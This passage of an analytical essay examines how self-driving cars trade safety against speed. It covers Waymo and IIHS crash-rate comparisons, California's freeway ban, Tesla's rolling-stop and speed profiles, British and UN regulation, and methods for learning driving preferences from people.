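The results also depend on the human benchmark. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* covers 56.7 million miles up to January 2025. Waymo's researchers built its benchmark from police-reported crashes and state mileage data, matching the types of vehicle and road and the places where Waymo's cars drove. The method is reasonable, but Waymo has an interest in the outcome, so an outside check is valuable.

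### The insurance institute's check

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) published such a check in July 2026. The main difficulty was that companies had to report almost any contact involving a self-driving car, even a scraped undercarriage, while people leave about half of all crashes unreported. Teoh and colleagues therefore read the description of each incident and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. At least two of the three researchers had to agree, and they discussed the remaining cases. They kept 736 crashes across all companies and judged that a reasonable person would have reported about 22% of them.

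Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles. That is 68% fewer per mile than human drivers had on the same kinds of road, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, it was 4% higher. Injury crashes were 81% less frequent overall, a reduction close to Waymo's own figure.

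The study also helps answer a question from the section on other drivers, whether cautious cars provoke people into hitting them. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, and were rear-ended 40% less often. The data end in December 2024, a year before Bindley's article, so they mostly cover the cars that people found too timid. If hesitation was causing rear-end collisions, something else about the cars more than made up for it, though they might have been hit even less often if they had hesitated less. The study leaves out the slightest bumps, which may be the most common result of hesitating.

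The researchers acknowledge that their judgements about what people would report were subjective. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* points out that the human average in the comparison includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. A lower crash rate therefore doesn't show that Waymo drives better than an attentive person. Many of the driverless cars also had nobody in them, which lowers the number of injury crashes even if the cars drive no better, because there are no passengers to injure.

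### Why the record can't tell us about style

Both sets of figures compare Waymo with human drivers, so they don't show whether an assertive Waymo is safer than a cautious one. Software doesn't drink or get distracted by a phone, so it could be safer than the average driver with either style.

Waymo also expanded to new cities, updated its software regularly and introduced new vehicles during the same period. If better sensors prevented ten crashes while shorter gaps caused five, the total would fall and the assertive style would look harmless. If Waymo made its cars more assertive and also sent them into more difficult traffic, crashes could rise and the style could look more dangerous than it is.

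An experiment could separate these effects. Waymo could randomly give some cars in a city the more cautious settings and others the more assertive ones, with everything else the same. At Waymo's present rate of injury crashes, about 33 million miles per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a doubling in those crashes. Waymo drove about five times that distance between its two reports. But detecting a 20% increase would take about 630 million miles per group, and detecting a doubling in serious-injury crashes would take about 2 billion.

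Smaller effects would be easier to find by looking at what happens before a crash, such as how often a driver behind has to brake hard after a Waymo merges, which the cars' sensors could record. The same experiment could measure how much each style delays other people, which is the reason Waymo gave for the change. We know that the cars crash much less than people do, but without both measurements we don't know how much risk, if any, Waymo accepted to make them less of a nuisance.

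### The freeway ban

California banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, effective 11 November 2026. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) blamed "recurring incursions" by Waymo's cars "into active construction zones" where people were working, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. Three Waymos had entered a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame, and another had apparently tried to get past a police traffic break.

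In a traffic break, police cars with their lights on weave slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back, for example so that someone can clear debris. Potter says in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that an officer had to swerve in front of the Waymo to slow it down. Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides in every area where it offered them.

Waymo had already paused freeway rides in May because its cars were driving into construction zones. A recall followed, after cars had driven past signs saying a ramp was closed (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). On 19 November, Waymo filed two more recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and the other for intersections where an officer directs traffic by hand. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*,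 puts the number of vehicles at 4,488, the whole fleet.

The second recall followed a collision. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that a Waymo had obeyed an officer's signals until something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Waymo finished updating its software to address this on 6 November, but was still working on a fix for closed lanes when it filed the recalls.

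Waymo had already tried updating its software to keep cars away from closed lanes. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) cites the federal recall notice in reporting at least eight incidents between 1 October and the update on 6 November. By this account, the three cars entered the construction zone a few days after the update, but the DMV dates that incident to 5 November, the day before. The incident would mean that the update had failed only if the later date is correct.

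None of the stated causes is assertiveness. The recall notice describes cars that failed to recognise closed lanes properly. If the software classifies a closed lane as open, it calculates no extra risk from using the lane, so even an extremely high weight on risk won't keep the car out. A cautious style might help when the classification is uncertain, because the car could slow down at the first cones. A car with a stronger preference for progress may also be quicker to overtake a police car that is weaving slowly ahead. But I know of no evidence that Waymo's change of style caused any of these incidents.

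Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* explains the traffic break better, by treating driving as partly social. A person who has never seen a traffic break will still guess that an officer swerving around with the police car's lights on wants everyone to stay back. The written rules of the road don't cover this situation in much detail, so a self-driving car has to work out what the officer wants.

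The ban also shows that a regulator can learn little about rare dangers from a crash record. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents, so they did not change its 95% figure. The DMV acted because workers could have been hurt. Before it lifts the ban, it wants proof that the cars can reliably detect construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, and it has given no date.

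### Tesla's rolling stops

Tesla has given its customers more say in how the car drives. Its Full Self-Driving system steers, accelerates and brakes, but a person in the driver's seat must supervise it and remains responsible. A crash rate for these supervised cars therefore measures the software and its supervisor together, so we can't compare it directly with Waymo's. This description doesn't cover Tesla's robotaxi service, which began in Austin in 2025.

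In early 2022, Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 cars because a deliberate software feature let them roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph. According to Tesla's recall report, the feature worked only at junctions where every road had a stop sign and a speed limit of 30 mph or less, and only when the car had a clear view and detected no moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. Tesla knew of no crashes that the feature had caused, but agreed to switch it off after meetings with NHTSA.

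The rolling-stop feature was a fairly careful attempt to do what many people do. One San Francisco resident told Bindley that they make rolling stops, but only when it is safe, and don't want to get stuck behind a Waymo that stops completely on an empty street. But the resident didn't entirely trust a Waymo to judge when it is safe. That is the main argument against the feature, because its conditions depend on what the car detects. If the car misses a cyclist, it will roll through when it should have stopped. A full stop gives the car and the cyclist a few more seconds to notice each other.

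Berk (2024), in *How Will Self-Driving Cars Learn to Make Life-and-Death Choices?*, asks more generally whether self-driving cars may bend rules that people routinely bend. People also bend rules when they merge, turn left or drive around a stopped delivery van. NHTSA decided that self-driving cars may not roll through stop signs, but Waymo's cars still cross double yellow lines to get around trucks. One difference is that a rolling stop saves only a few seconds, while a car that waits behind a truck may block a street. Another is that Tesla had written the rolling stop into a setting that anyone could read.

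### From Sloth to Mad Max

Tesla drivers can choose among speed profiles such as Sloth, Chill, Standard and Hurry. In October 2025, the company added one called Mad Max, which, according to the release notes, drives faster and changes lanes more often than Hurry. NHTSA responded that it was in contact with Tesla to gather information, and that the human driver was fully responsible for obeying traffic laws. Earlier that month, NHTSA had opened an investigation into nearly 2.9 million Teslas after reports that Tesla's driver-assistance system had run red lights and driven in the wrong direction.

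A profile like this lets the driver trade risk for time without seeing the exchange rate. Suppose a faster profile drives 20 km of motorway at 130 km/h instead of 110 (illustrative speeds, not Tesla's). It saves about 100 seconds. Under the assumptions of the speed model in the section on how much risk a trip is worth, it also nearly doubles the risk of a death on the trip, adding about 1.4 in 10 million. The faster profile is worth choosing only if one death counts for less than about 23 years of delay, but the monetary value that the model used for a life implied 74 years. Few drivers who select Mad Max will have made this calculation, and some of the added risk falls on people in other cars.

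Supervision is a weaker safeguard for the faster profiles because they leave the supervisor less time to act. If the car follows one second behind another and the supervisor takes a second and a half to react, the supervisor can't correct a late response by the software in time. IIHS also warns that people's attention fades because supervising a partly automated car is monotonous, and that many trust the technology too much.

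NHTSA is right that the driver of a supervised Tesla is legally responsible, but this gives Tesla less reason to be careful than Waymo has. If the car breaks a rule, Tesla can blame the person who chose the driving profile and failed to intervene, while Waymo has nobody else to blame when its driverless cars do the same.

In September 2026, a Belgian road-safety group published a test of Tesla's system around Brussels. The car exceeded the limit in most of the 30 km/h zones and tried to pass cyclists where this was illegal, according to *Tesla Full Self-Driving repeatedly exceeded speed limits* (Sinkewicz, 2026). Such a test shows much more about driving style than a crash rate does, because it records what the car does near people who are easily hurt. However, it doesn't measure how often the car crashes, and a car can exceed a limit because it has misread a sign.

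A petition in October 2026 raised concerns about Tesla's system in school zones. A petition is not a finding, but a few kilometres per hour can matter near a school. Suppose a car travelling at 30 km/h responds in one second, brakes at 8 m/s² and stops just short of a child who has stepped out. At 40 km/h, with the same response time and braking, it would hit the child at about 36 km/h. The higher speed would save six seconds over a 200-metre school zone.

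### "Careful and competent" in British law

American regulators mostly dealt with the cases above one at a time, through recalls and permits. Britain has tried to set a general standard in advance. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government must publish a statement of safety principles for deciding which vehicles may drive themselves. The principles must aim to ensure that self-driving vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and that they make the roads safer.

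A car could crash less often than the average human driver and still fail the first requirement, because a careful and competent driver is never drunk or looking at a phone. Waymo's figures alone would not show that its cars pass, since the company compares them with the whole driving population. The reference-driver models described earlier are closer to the Act's standard.

The phrase resembles one that British courts use for human drivers. Someone drives carelessly if their driving falls below what we would expect of a competent and careful driver, and dangerously if it falls far below. Courts apply this standard after the event to one person's driving in one place, but an engineer has to apply it in advance to every place a car might go.

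The government is bringing the Act into force in stages. In 2025, it asked for evidence on how to write the safety principles, including what "careful and competent" should mean. It also brought forward a permit scheme for pilot driverless taxi and bus services to spring 2026, and said it aimed to have the full system in place in the second half of 2027. Waymo plans to launch in London, so its new driving style may be one of the first that British officials judge.

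The standard leaves a lot for them to decide. One careful driver may keep two seconds behind the car in front and another three, and a court would probably not fault either. The Act also requires a self-driving vehicle to have an "acceptably low risk" of committing a traffic offence. This is a risk cap, and like the caps in the second section, it needs a number. It could allow or forbid crossing the double yellow line in Ludwick's example, depending on whether officials accept a small, deliberate violation that clears the road.

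Both aims concern safety, so neither specifies how much delay a company should accept to make its cars safer. A fleet could also meet both while increasing the danger to cyclists, if it reduced the danger to everyone else by more.

### A UN rule with numbers in it

By contrast, UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2020, writes some of the numbers into law. It covers systems that keep a car in its lane on roads without pedestrians or cyclists, while a driver stays ready to take over. At 50 km/h, for example, the car must stay at least 1.5 seconds, or about 21 metres, behind the vehicle in front. That is a little less than the 25 metres common in German practice and about half the 41 metres that Intel's suggested values for RSS would require.

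The regulation also specifies which crashes the car must avoid when another driver cuts in. Suppose the other car is slower by *v* metres per second and has been visibly moving over for at least 0.72 seconds. The self-driving car must avoid a collision if, when the other car enters its lane, the time to collision is more than

*v* ÷ (2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds

The first term is the time to collision that the car needs to lose its extra speed by braking at 6 m/s². The second gives the car 0.35 seconds to respond. If the other car is 5 m/s slower, the threshold is about 0.77 seconds, or a gap of just under 4 metres. A system that meets the UN rule must therefore avoid a crash when a car merges 7 metres ahead at this speed difference, which the previous section's driver could not do because they took a second and a half to respond.

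Anyone can test a car against a rule like this, and a company knows in advance whether its car will pass. But people still had to choose the values of 6 m/s² and 0.35 seconds, and the rule doesn't guarantee that the car will avoid hitting a driver who cuts in slightly closer. Precise rules also cover only the situations their writers anticipated. Regulation 157 has no guidance on crosswalks, four-way stops or delivery vans, where Waymo's change of style matters most. It also sets a minimum gap but doesn't specify how far above that minimum a car should stay, so a car may comply and still be cautious enough to annoy the drivers behind it.

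The British standard applies to all driving but decides few cases, so a regulator could combine it with numerical rules like the UN's, which fully decide the few cases they cover. The numbers would apply to common manoeuvres such as following and merging, and the careful-driver standard would apply to the rest.

### Who should choose the style

At present, the choice belongs to companies, with some of it passed on to Tesla's customers, and regulators step in when something goes wrong.

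Passengers have a natural claim to choose the driving style, because they know why they are travelling and how much a late arrival would matter, and the company and the government don't. People who drive themselves already choose their style, and a nervous passenger should be able to ask for a gentler ride. Shai Shalev-Shwartz of Mobileye told Berk that the company's software can support different styles, so that a self-driving sports car might drive more aggressively than a minivan. In that case, the customer would choose the style when buying the car.

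But a passenger who picks a faster profile puts other people at greater risk too, and a pedestrian crossing in front of the car has no say in that choice. People who drive themselves also put others at risk by driving faster, but they can lose their licence for it, while a robotaxi passenger can't.

Companies know the most about what their software can do. They can see from millions of trips which gaps are safe and correct a bad setting across a whole fleet overnight. They also lose a great deal from a serious crash, as Cruise did. But their interests differ from the public's. Berk notes that robotaxis that reach their destinations sooner can make more trips and more profit, though perhaps at more risk. The anthropologist Melissa Cefkin, who has worked with Nissan and Waymo, says such decisions become ethical questions when we ask whose interests they serve, such as those of passengers, robotaxi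 services or other road users.

Companies can also choose caution. Volvo told Berk that its self-driving cars would drive calmly and within the speed limit, and hoped that this would improve other people's driving. Cefkin thinks calm driving can spread. But if only one company chooses a calm style, it may lose customers to a competitor whose cars drive faster.

The case for letting the public choose how self-driving cars drive is that everyone on the street bears the consequences. Shalev-Shwartz says that Mobileye can tune its cars to match how people drive in each city, but doesn't think it necessarily should. He wants regulators to decide whether they like how people drive there now or would prefer something different. This seems right to me, because imitating local drivers is also a choice, and a city trying to reduce speeding may not want thousands of new cars that speed.

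Leaving the choice to the public also has problems. Legislation is slow compared with the software, which changes every few weeks. Regulators may notice a blocked street or a viral video much sooner than a small rise in risk spread over millions of trips. Drivers may also outvote the people who walk and cycle, so a democratic decision can still put the risk on a minority.

I think these decisions should be divided according to whom they affect. The public should set limits on what affects people outside the car, such as headway, the gaps it may take, its speed near crossings and how closely it passes a cyclist. A regulator could check all of these from the roadside. Companies could choose within the limits if they published their settings, and passengers could choose how gently the car accelerates or whether it takes a quieter route. One of the planners in the first section already works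 similarly, since it learns how fast a passenger likes to go but keeps the weight on collision risk fixed.

The hardest case for this division is a passenger with an emergency. Someone driving a friend with a heart attack to hospital can speed and explain it to a court later, but a robotaxi with a fixed speed limit would not exceed it. An emergency button would help, though people who are merely late would press it too. The public would have to decide who may use it, how much extra risk the car may impose on others, and what happens to someone who lies.

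## Learning the trade-off from people

Engineers don't have to specify the trade-off themselves if the car can learn it from people. *Artificial Intelligence* argues that a machine that is unsure what people want has a reason to act cautiously, ask permission, learn by watching people, and let them overrule it. The textbook also shows that a machine has a positive incentive to let someone switch it off if and only if it is uncertain about the human objective.

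The delivery van example from the first section shows why an uncertain car benefits from asking. Passing the van saves 60 seconds and adds a 1 in 10 million chance of injury. Suppose the car gives equal probability to two exchange rates, 10 and 30 years of delay per injury. At 10 years, the added risk is as bad as 32 seconds of delay, so passing gains 28 seconds. At 30 years, it is as bad as 95 seconds, so passing loses 35. Passing loses about 3 seconds on average, so a car that had to decide alone would wait. A car that could ask would pass only if the answer was 10 years, which gains 14 seconds on average, so asking is worth up to 14 seconds. It would be worth nothing to a car that was already certain of the rate.

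This assumes the person gives the right answer. If they were right less than about 55% of the time, the car would do better to wait without asking. The car also has no time to ask when a child steps into the road, so it must do most of its learning beforehand.

### Copying drivers

The simplest way to learn from people is to imitate them. Zhu and Zhao (2021), in *A Survey of Deep RL and IL for Autonomous Driving Policy Learning*, describe the basic method, behaviour cloning. The software chooses an action for each recorded situation, and training reduces the squared difference between that action and the expert's. This works well in situations like the recorded ones, but errors compound when the car drifts slightly from where a human would be, reaches a position the recordings don't cover, and makes a bigger error there. A method called DAgger reduces this problem by letting the software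 drive and asking an expert what to do in the situations it gets into.

Imitation assumes that the recorded people drove as the car should drive. If training measures only the distance from the human's path, it also ignores the consequences of an error, so a path half a metre closer to a cyclist gets the same penalty as one half a metre farther away.

Inverse reinforcement learning, which Sadigh's group used to predict other drivers, instead looks for an objective that would explain what people did. A learned objective can apply on roads that nobody recorded. But many objectives explain the same driving. Someone who waits behind the van might have an exchange rate of 20 years or 2,000, and an objective that scores every path equally is consistent with any behaviour at all. A common solution is to assume that drivers usually choose well but not always, with

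probability of a path ∝ e^(score of the path)

If drivers pass a certain kind of van three times as often as they wait, passing must score ln 3, or about 1.1, higher than waiting. The method assumes that people's mistakes follow this pattern and that the score includes everything drivers care about.

### Comparing two drives

A person can also watch two drives and say which is better. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes a cycle in which the software drives, people compare pairs of short segments, and training adjusts the reward to fit their answers. According to *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026), the classical methods use the Bradley–Terry model, in which

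P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

Suppose a passenger compares three drives to the same place:

| Drive | Time | Risk of injury |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 20 minutes | 1 in 10 million |
| B | 18 minutes | 2 in 10 million |
| C | 15 minutes | 2 in 10 million |

If the passenger prefers A to B, avoiding a 1 in 10 million chance of injury is worth more than 120 seconds to them. In the notation of the first section,

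*a* ÷ *b* > 120 × 10,000,000 = 1.2 billion seconds

or about 38 years. If they also prefer C to A, the same risk is worth less than 300 seconds, so their exchange rate is below about 95 years. Two answers have narrowed it to between 38 and 95 years.

People are inconsistent, so the Bradley–Terry model treats each answer as evidence rather than a strict bound. If one point of score equals a minute of delay, someone with an exchange rate of 60 years would choose A over B 76% of the time, and someone with a rate of 20 years would do so 28% of the time. A single choice of A therefore favours 60 years over 20 by a factor of 2.7.

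The method assumes that people can judge what they are comparing, but nobody can see a 1 in 10 million difference in risk by watching two drives. Researchers could display the risk next to each video. The answers would then usefully show how people trade time against a stated risk, but someone would still have to calculate that risk for every drive.

### Assistance games

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues put the textbook's idea into mathematical form in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). *AssistanceZero* (2025) defines an assistance game as one in which a human and a machine act to increase the same reward, but only the human knows the parameters that determine it. For a car, one of these parameters could be the exchange rate. The machine starts with a probability for each possible value and updates these probabilities as it watches the human.

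Because the reward is shared, the human has a reason to teach. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports a proof that demonstrating a task as if nobody were learning from it is not the best strategy in such a game. The car learns very little when the human passes a van that almost anyone would pass. A good teacher would look for vans close to their own threshold for passing, pass one and wait behind the next. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) found this kind of teaching in the solutions to its games, and the robot did better for the human when it interpreted the human's actions as teaching.

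To learn from people how to trade off safety against speed, a car needs a good model of how they choose. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), the robot's inference from one action depends on the human's entire policy. If a passenger is impatient one morning and the car treats that as a lasting preference, it will learn the wrong trade-off.

Assistance games are much less developed than the other methods. *AssistanceZero* describes earlier examples with about ten or fewer possible reward parameters and goals such as collecting lemons, though the paper's own environment has about 10⁴⁰⁰ possibilities. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient algorithms for another version of the problem. But these games typically have one human with one objective, while a car shares the road with many people who want different things.

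### How people want to be driven

A car that learns from its owner's driving may not drive the way the owner wants. Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, tested this with 15 students. The students first drove in a simulator. In a later session, they rode as passengers while the car repeated some of the same tasks, including lane changes and turns at junctions, in four styles: aggressive, defensive, another student's and their own. The researchers didn't tell them that one style was their own, and disguised it by changing the scenery and smoothing the car's path.

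The students rated each style for comfort, safety, everyday use and similarity to their own driving. The researchers measured how defensive each style was from features such as headway and speed at junctions. On average, the students preferred a more defensive style than their own. Depending on the task, 80% to 93% preferred the style they thought was closest to theirs, but 46% to 67% misidentified their own style. The style they preferred had a correlation of 0.86 with the style they thought was theirs, which had a correlation of only 0.40 with their actual style.

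The study had only 15 participants, and the pattern varied by task. The difference between preferred and actual style was statistically significant on two of the four tasks. On another, the students already drove so defensively that, on average, they preferred a less defensive style than their own. The main test also treated each person's answers on different tasks as independent observations, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The simulator didn't move, so the students couldn't feel the car brake.

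Other studies have found similar results. In *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (2024), people in a simulator also misclassified their own style and generally rated it below two other styles, one of which was passive. FAU's *Do Passengers Want Self-Driving Cars to Behave More or Less Like Them?* reports a survey in which most people preferred a less aggressive version of their own driving.

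So the same person may make one trade-off when driving and another as a passenger. For comfort, it seems right to follow the passenger's preference. For risk, it is less clear which preference to use, because a pedestrian is in the same danger whichever seat the person is in. Learning from comparisons still has an advantage over imitation, because people can compare drives they would never have produced themselves.

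### Driving models trained on people's judgements

Waymo's *WOD-E2E* dataset (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) contains such comparisons. Its 4,021 scenes are of a kind that makes up less than 0.03% of driving. For some of them, the researchers released scores from trained raters, who chose three possible paths for the car in each scene and scored them from 0 to 10. A path starts with 10 points and loses 2 for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for unnecessary braking or inefficiency. Raters may deduct more if a path has several faults.

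These deductions set how much each fault counts relative to the others, and the raters didn't choose them. The deduction for a near miss with no other fault is 2 points, the same as for one unnecessary brake plus one needless hesitation, unless the rater deducts extra for the combination. A model trained on the scores therefore learns a mix of the raters' judgments and those of the scoring system's designers.

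The way the dataset scores a model's path loses more information. A path gets the full score of a rated path if it stays close enough to that path, which at 40 km/h or faster means within 1 metre sideways and 4 metres lengthways after three seconds. A metre can be the difference between passing a cyclist and hitting one. A path far from all three rated paths gets 4 points, whether it leads into oncoming traffic or is a harmless option that the raters didn't select.

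Even so, the scores measure something other than how closely a model imitates recorded driving. Across 19 models submitted to Waymo, those closest to the recorded driving did not always score best.

In *Poutine*, Rowe, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2025) trained a model by imitation, then rewarded it for high rater scores on 479 scenes. The second stage raised its test score from 7.91 to 7.99, and the model ranked first in Waymo's 2025 challenge. The small gain is not surprising, because imitation alone had nearly matched the recorded driving on the validation scenes (8.12 against 8.13). But *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) warns that training on such a reward can overfit to the thresholds in the metric. The metric has a one-metre tolerance, so a higher score may not mean better judgement about a cyclist.

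Takeovers, when a driver takes control from the software, are another source of judgements. In *Improving While Deployed*, Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2026) used 11,162 takeovers from vehicles in three Chinese cities. Drivers sometimes take over too late, or when the car is doing fine, so copying them can teach the car to react late or to avoid reasonable manoeuvres. Ren and colleagues generated alternatives by moving each correction up to 2.5 seconds earlier and by varying the model's own plans. They trained a scorer to rank these alternatives, treating what the car did just before a takeover as suspect. The scorer replaced about a third of the recorded paths from just before takeovers with better ones.

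They tested the result in 587 difficult scenes reconstructed from real drives. The original model completed 70.9% without a collision or other failure, direct imitation of the takeovers raised this to 75.3%, and the corrected version reached 81.6%. This is good evidence that people's corrections are useful and that copying them exactly is a mistake. In the 49 hardest scenes, which resembled the delivery van example, with an obstacle to pass and oncoming traffic, successes rose only from 20 to 25. The other vehicles didn't react to the car, which may have made some scenes harder or easier than on the road.

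In *Drive My Way*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to drive like particular people. They recorded 30 drivers in a simulator and let the user add instructions such as "I'm in a rush". A language model translated each instruction into weights for safety, efficiency and comfort, which experts reviewed. Aggressive instructions also lowered the minimum time to collision that the car would accept. Compared with conservative instructions, they raised the average speed from 6.2 to 7.7 metres per second and reduced the success rate from 71.6% to 67.4%. A passenger who says they are in a rush has probably not agreed to a lower success rate in return for a faster drive.

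Ten evaluators rated how closely the model's driving resembled each driver's own. The average ratings for the four drivers reported were between 7.8 and 8.7 out of 10. These ratings measure whether the model drives as people do, but Basu and colleagues found that people may want a car to drive differently from how they do.

Some of the preferences in this research come partly from AI models. *VL-DPO* (2026) uses Google's Gemini to guide the training and human ratings to evaluate it. *DriveJudge* (2026) tests driving metrics on comparisons that GPT-4 made and people verified. Using AI models is cheaper than asking people every time, but a model trained this way may learn another model's predictions of what people prefer.

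### Crashes are too rare

In one case study, Xu and colleagues searched about 6.4 million miles of driving logs for unusual scenes. At the rate IIHS reports for roads other than freeways, human drivers would have about 26 police-reported crashes over that distance. There is far less data on any particular manoeuvre. If passing a van carries a 1 in 10 million chance of injury, we would need about 100 million recorded passes to expect ten injuries.

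Without good estimates of risk, driving data reveal only the product of the chance of an injury and how much the driver wants to avoid one. Suppose someone waits 60 seconds behind the van. Software that estimates the risk of passing at 1 in 10 million infers an exchange rate above 19 years of delay per injury. With an estimate of 1 in a million, it infers only that the rate is above 1.9 years.

A defender of learning can reply that the planner needs only the product of the estimated risk and the exchange rate. If the software overestimates every risk tenfold, it will infer an exchange rate ten times too low, and the two errors will cancel when it drives. People also reveal this product every time they accept or refuse a gap, so learning it doesn't require crashes.

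I think this is a good reply for common manoeuvres. But the errors no longer cancel if the software overestimates risk by day and underestimates it at night, or if the car's abilities differ from a person's. A car that responds twice as fast as a person can safely take some smaller gaps, while a car that sees badly in fog needs larger ones there. To adjust for this, the planner needs to estimate the risk separately from the exchange rate. Crash records and simulations can help if they supply the information that the driving data lack.

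### Drivers make mistakes

Suppose a driver passes a van to save 10 seconds and believes this adds a 1 in 100 million chance of injury. The choice implies that the driver would trade one injury for less than 32 years of saved time. If the true risk is ten times higher, software that uses the true risk will infer a rate below 3.2 years and greatly underestimate how much the driver cares about injuries. Such mistakes are likely because, as Monash Lens' *The case for coding automated vehicles with human values* (2024) notes, people tend to overestimate their driving ability. *Artificial Intelligence* also acknowledges that our preferences are hard to infer from our choices because the relationship between them is complicated.

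Speeding has the same ambiguity. A driver doing 40 km/h in a 30 km/h zone may value time highly, underestimate the danger, or be following the car ahead, and the recording may look the same in each case. This is a problem for Elluswamy's view that a network learns human values by training on human data.

Companies can choose whom and what to learn from. In *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, Elluswamy explains that Tesla's cars produce more driving data than the company could store, so it selects a small part for training. Researchers can also correct for mistakes, as Ren and colleagues did with late takeovers. The method of Malik and colleagues doesn't require the human to be perfectly rational. Asking drivers how dangerous they thought a manoeuvre was would help to distinguish a mistaken belief about the danger from a preference for speed.

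These remedies work, but each requires a standard for good driving that doesn't come from the driving itself. Traffic law provides one for speeding, but it provides no way to tell whether someone who leaves a cyclist 1.2 metres instead of 1.5 has misjudged the risk or accepted it.

### Other people, and disagreement

If a car learns only from its passengers, it may learn to save them time in ways that are worse for people outside the car. A fairly simple solution is to ask those people too. Pedestrians could compare drives filmed from the kerb, and cyclists could compare how closely a car passes them. The measurements of social value orientation also suggest that human drivers give some weight to other people, so even ordinary driving data reflect some consideration for them.

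But then someone has to combine people's answers. Knox and colleagues found no research on measuring how well an objective serves everyone with a stake in it. Suppose five people have exchange rates of 5, 20, 40, 75 and 400 years. With three cars stuck behind the self-driving car, the threshold for passing the van was 76 years. A car that uses the median rate, 40 years, would pass, but one that uses the mean, 108 years, would wait, even though four of the five people would pass. More data about their preferences would not determine which average to use.

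A single model fitted to everyone's answers can hide disagreement among raters. If half of them strongly prefer drive A and half strongly prefer drive B, the Bradley–Terry model gives the two drives equal scores, as if everyone were indifferent. *DriveJudge* removed comparisons without a clear preference from its test. This makes sense for checking whether a metric gets clear cases right, but the removed cases may include those where the exchange rate matters most. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* points out that answers also depend on the raters' instructions and how the scenario is presented.

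When a choice affects only the passenger, the car can learn a separate setting for each person, so passengers don't have to agree. This works well for the textbook's question of how gently to accelerate, steer and brake. The textbook's question about annoying other drivers is harder, but researchers can ask those drivers which manoeuvres bother them and measure how long they have to wait.

Learning from people helps least with the trade-off between progress and injury. Surveys can show how people weigh time against a stated risk, and driving data can show which gaps in traffic they accept. But someone still has to estimate the real risks, decide which human choices were mistakes, and choose how much each person's preference counts. A car could wait whenever people disagree, but if a single objection were enough to make it wait, it would never drive.
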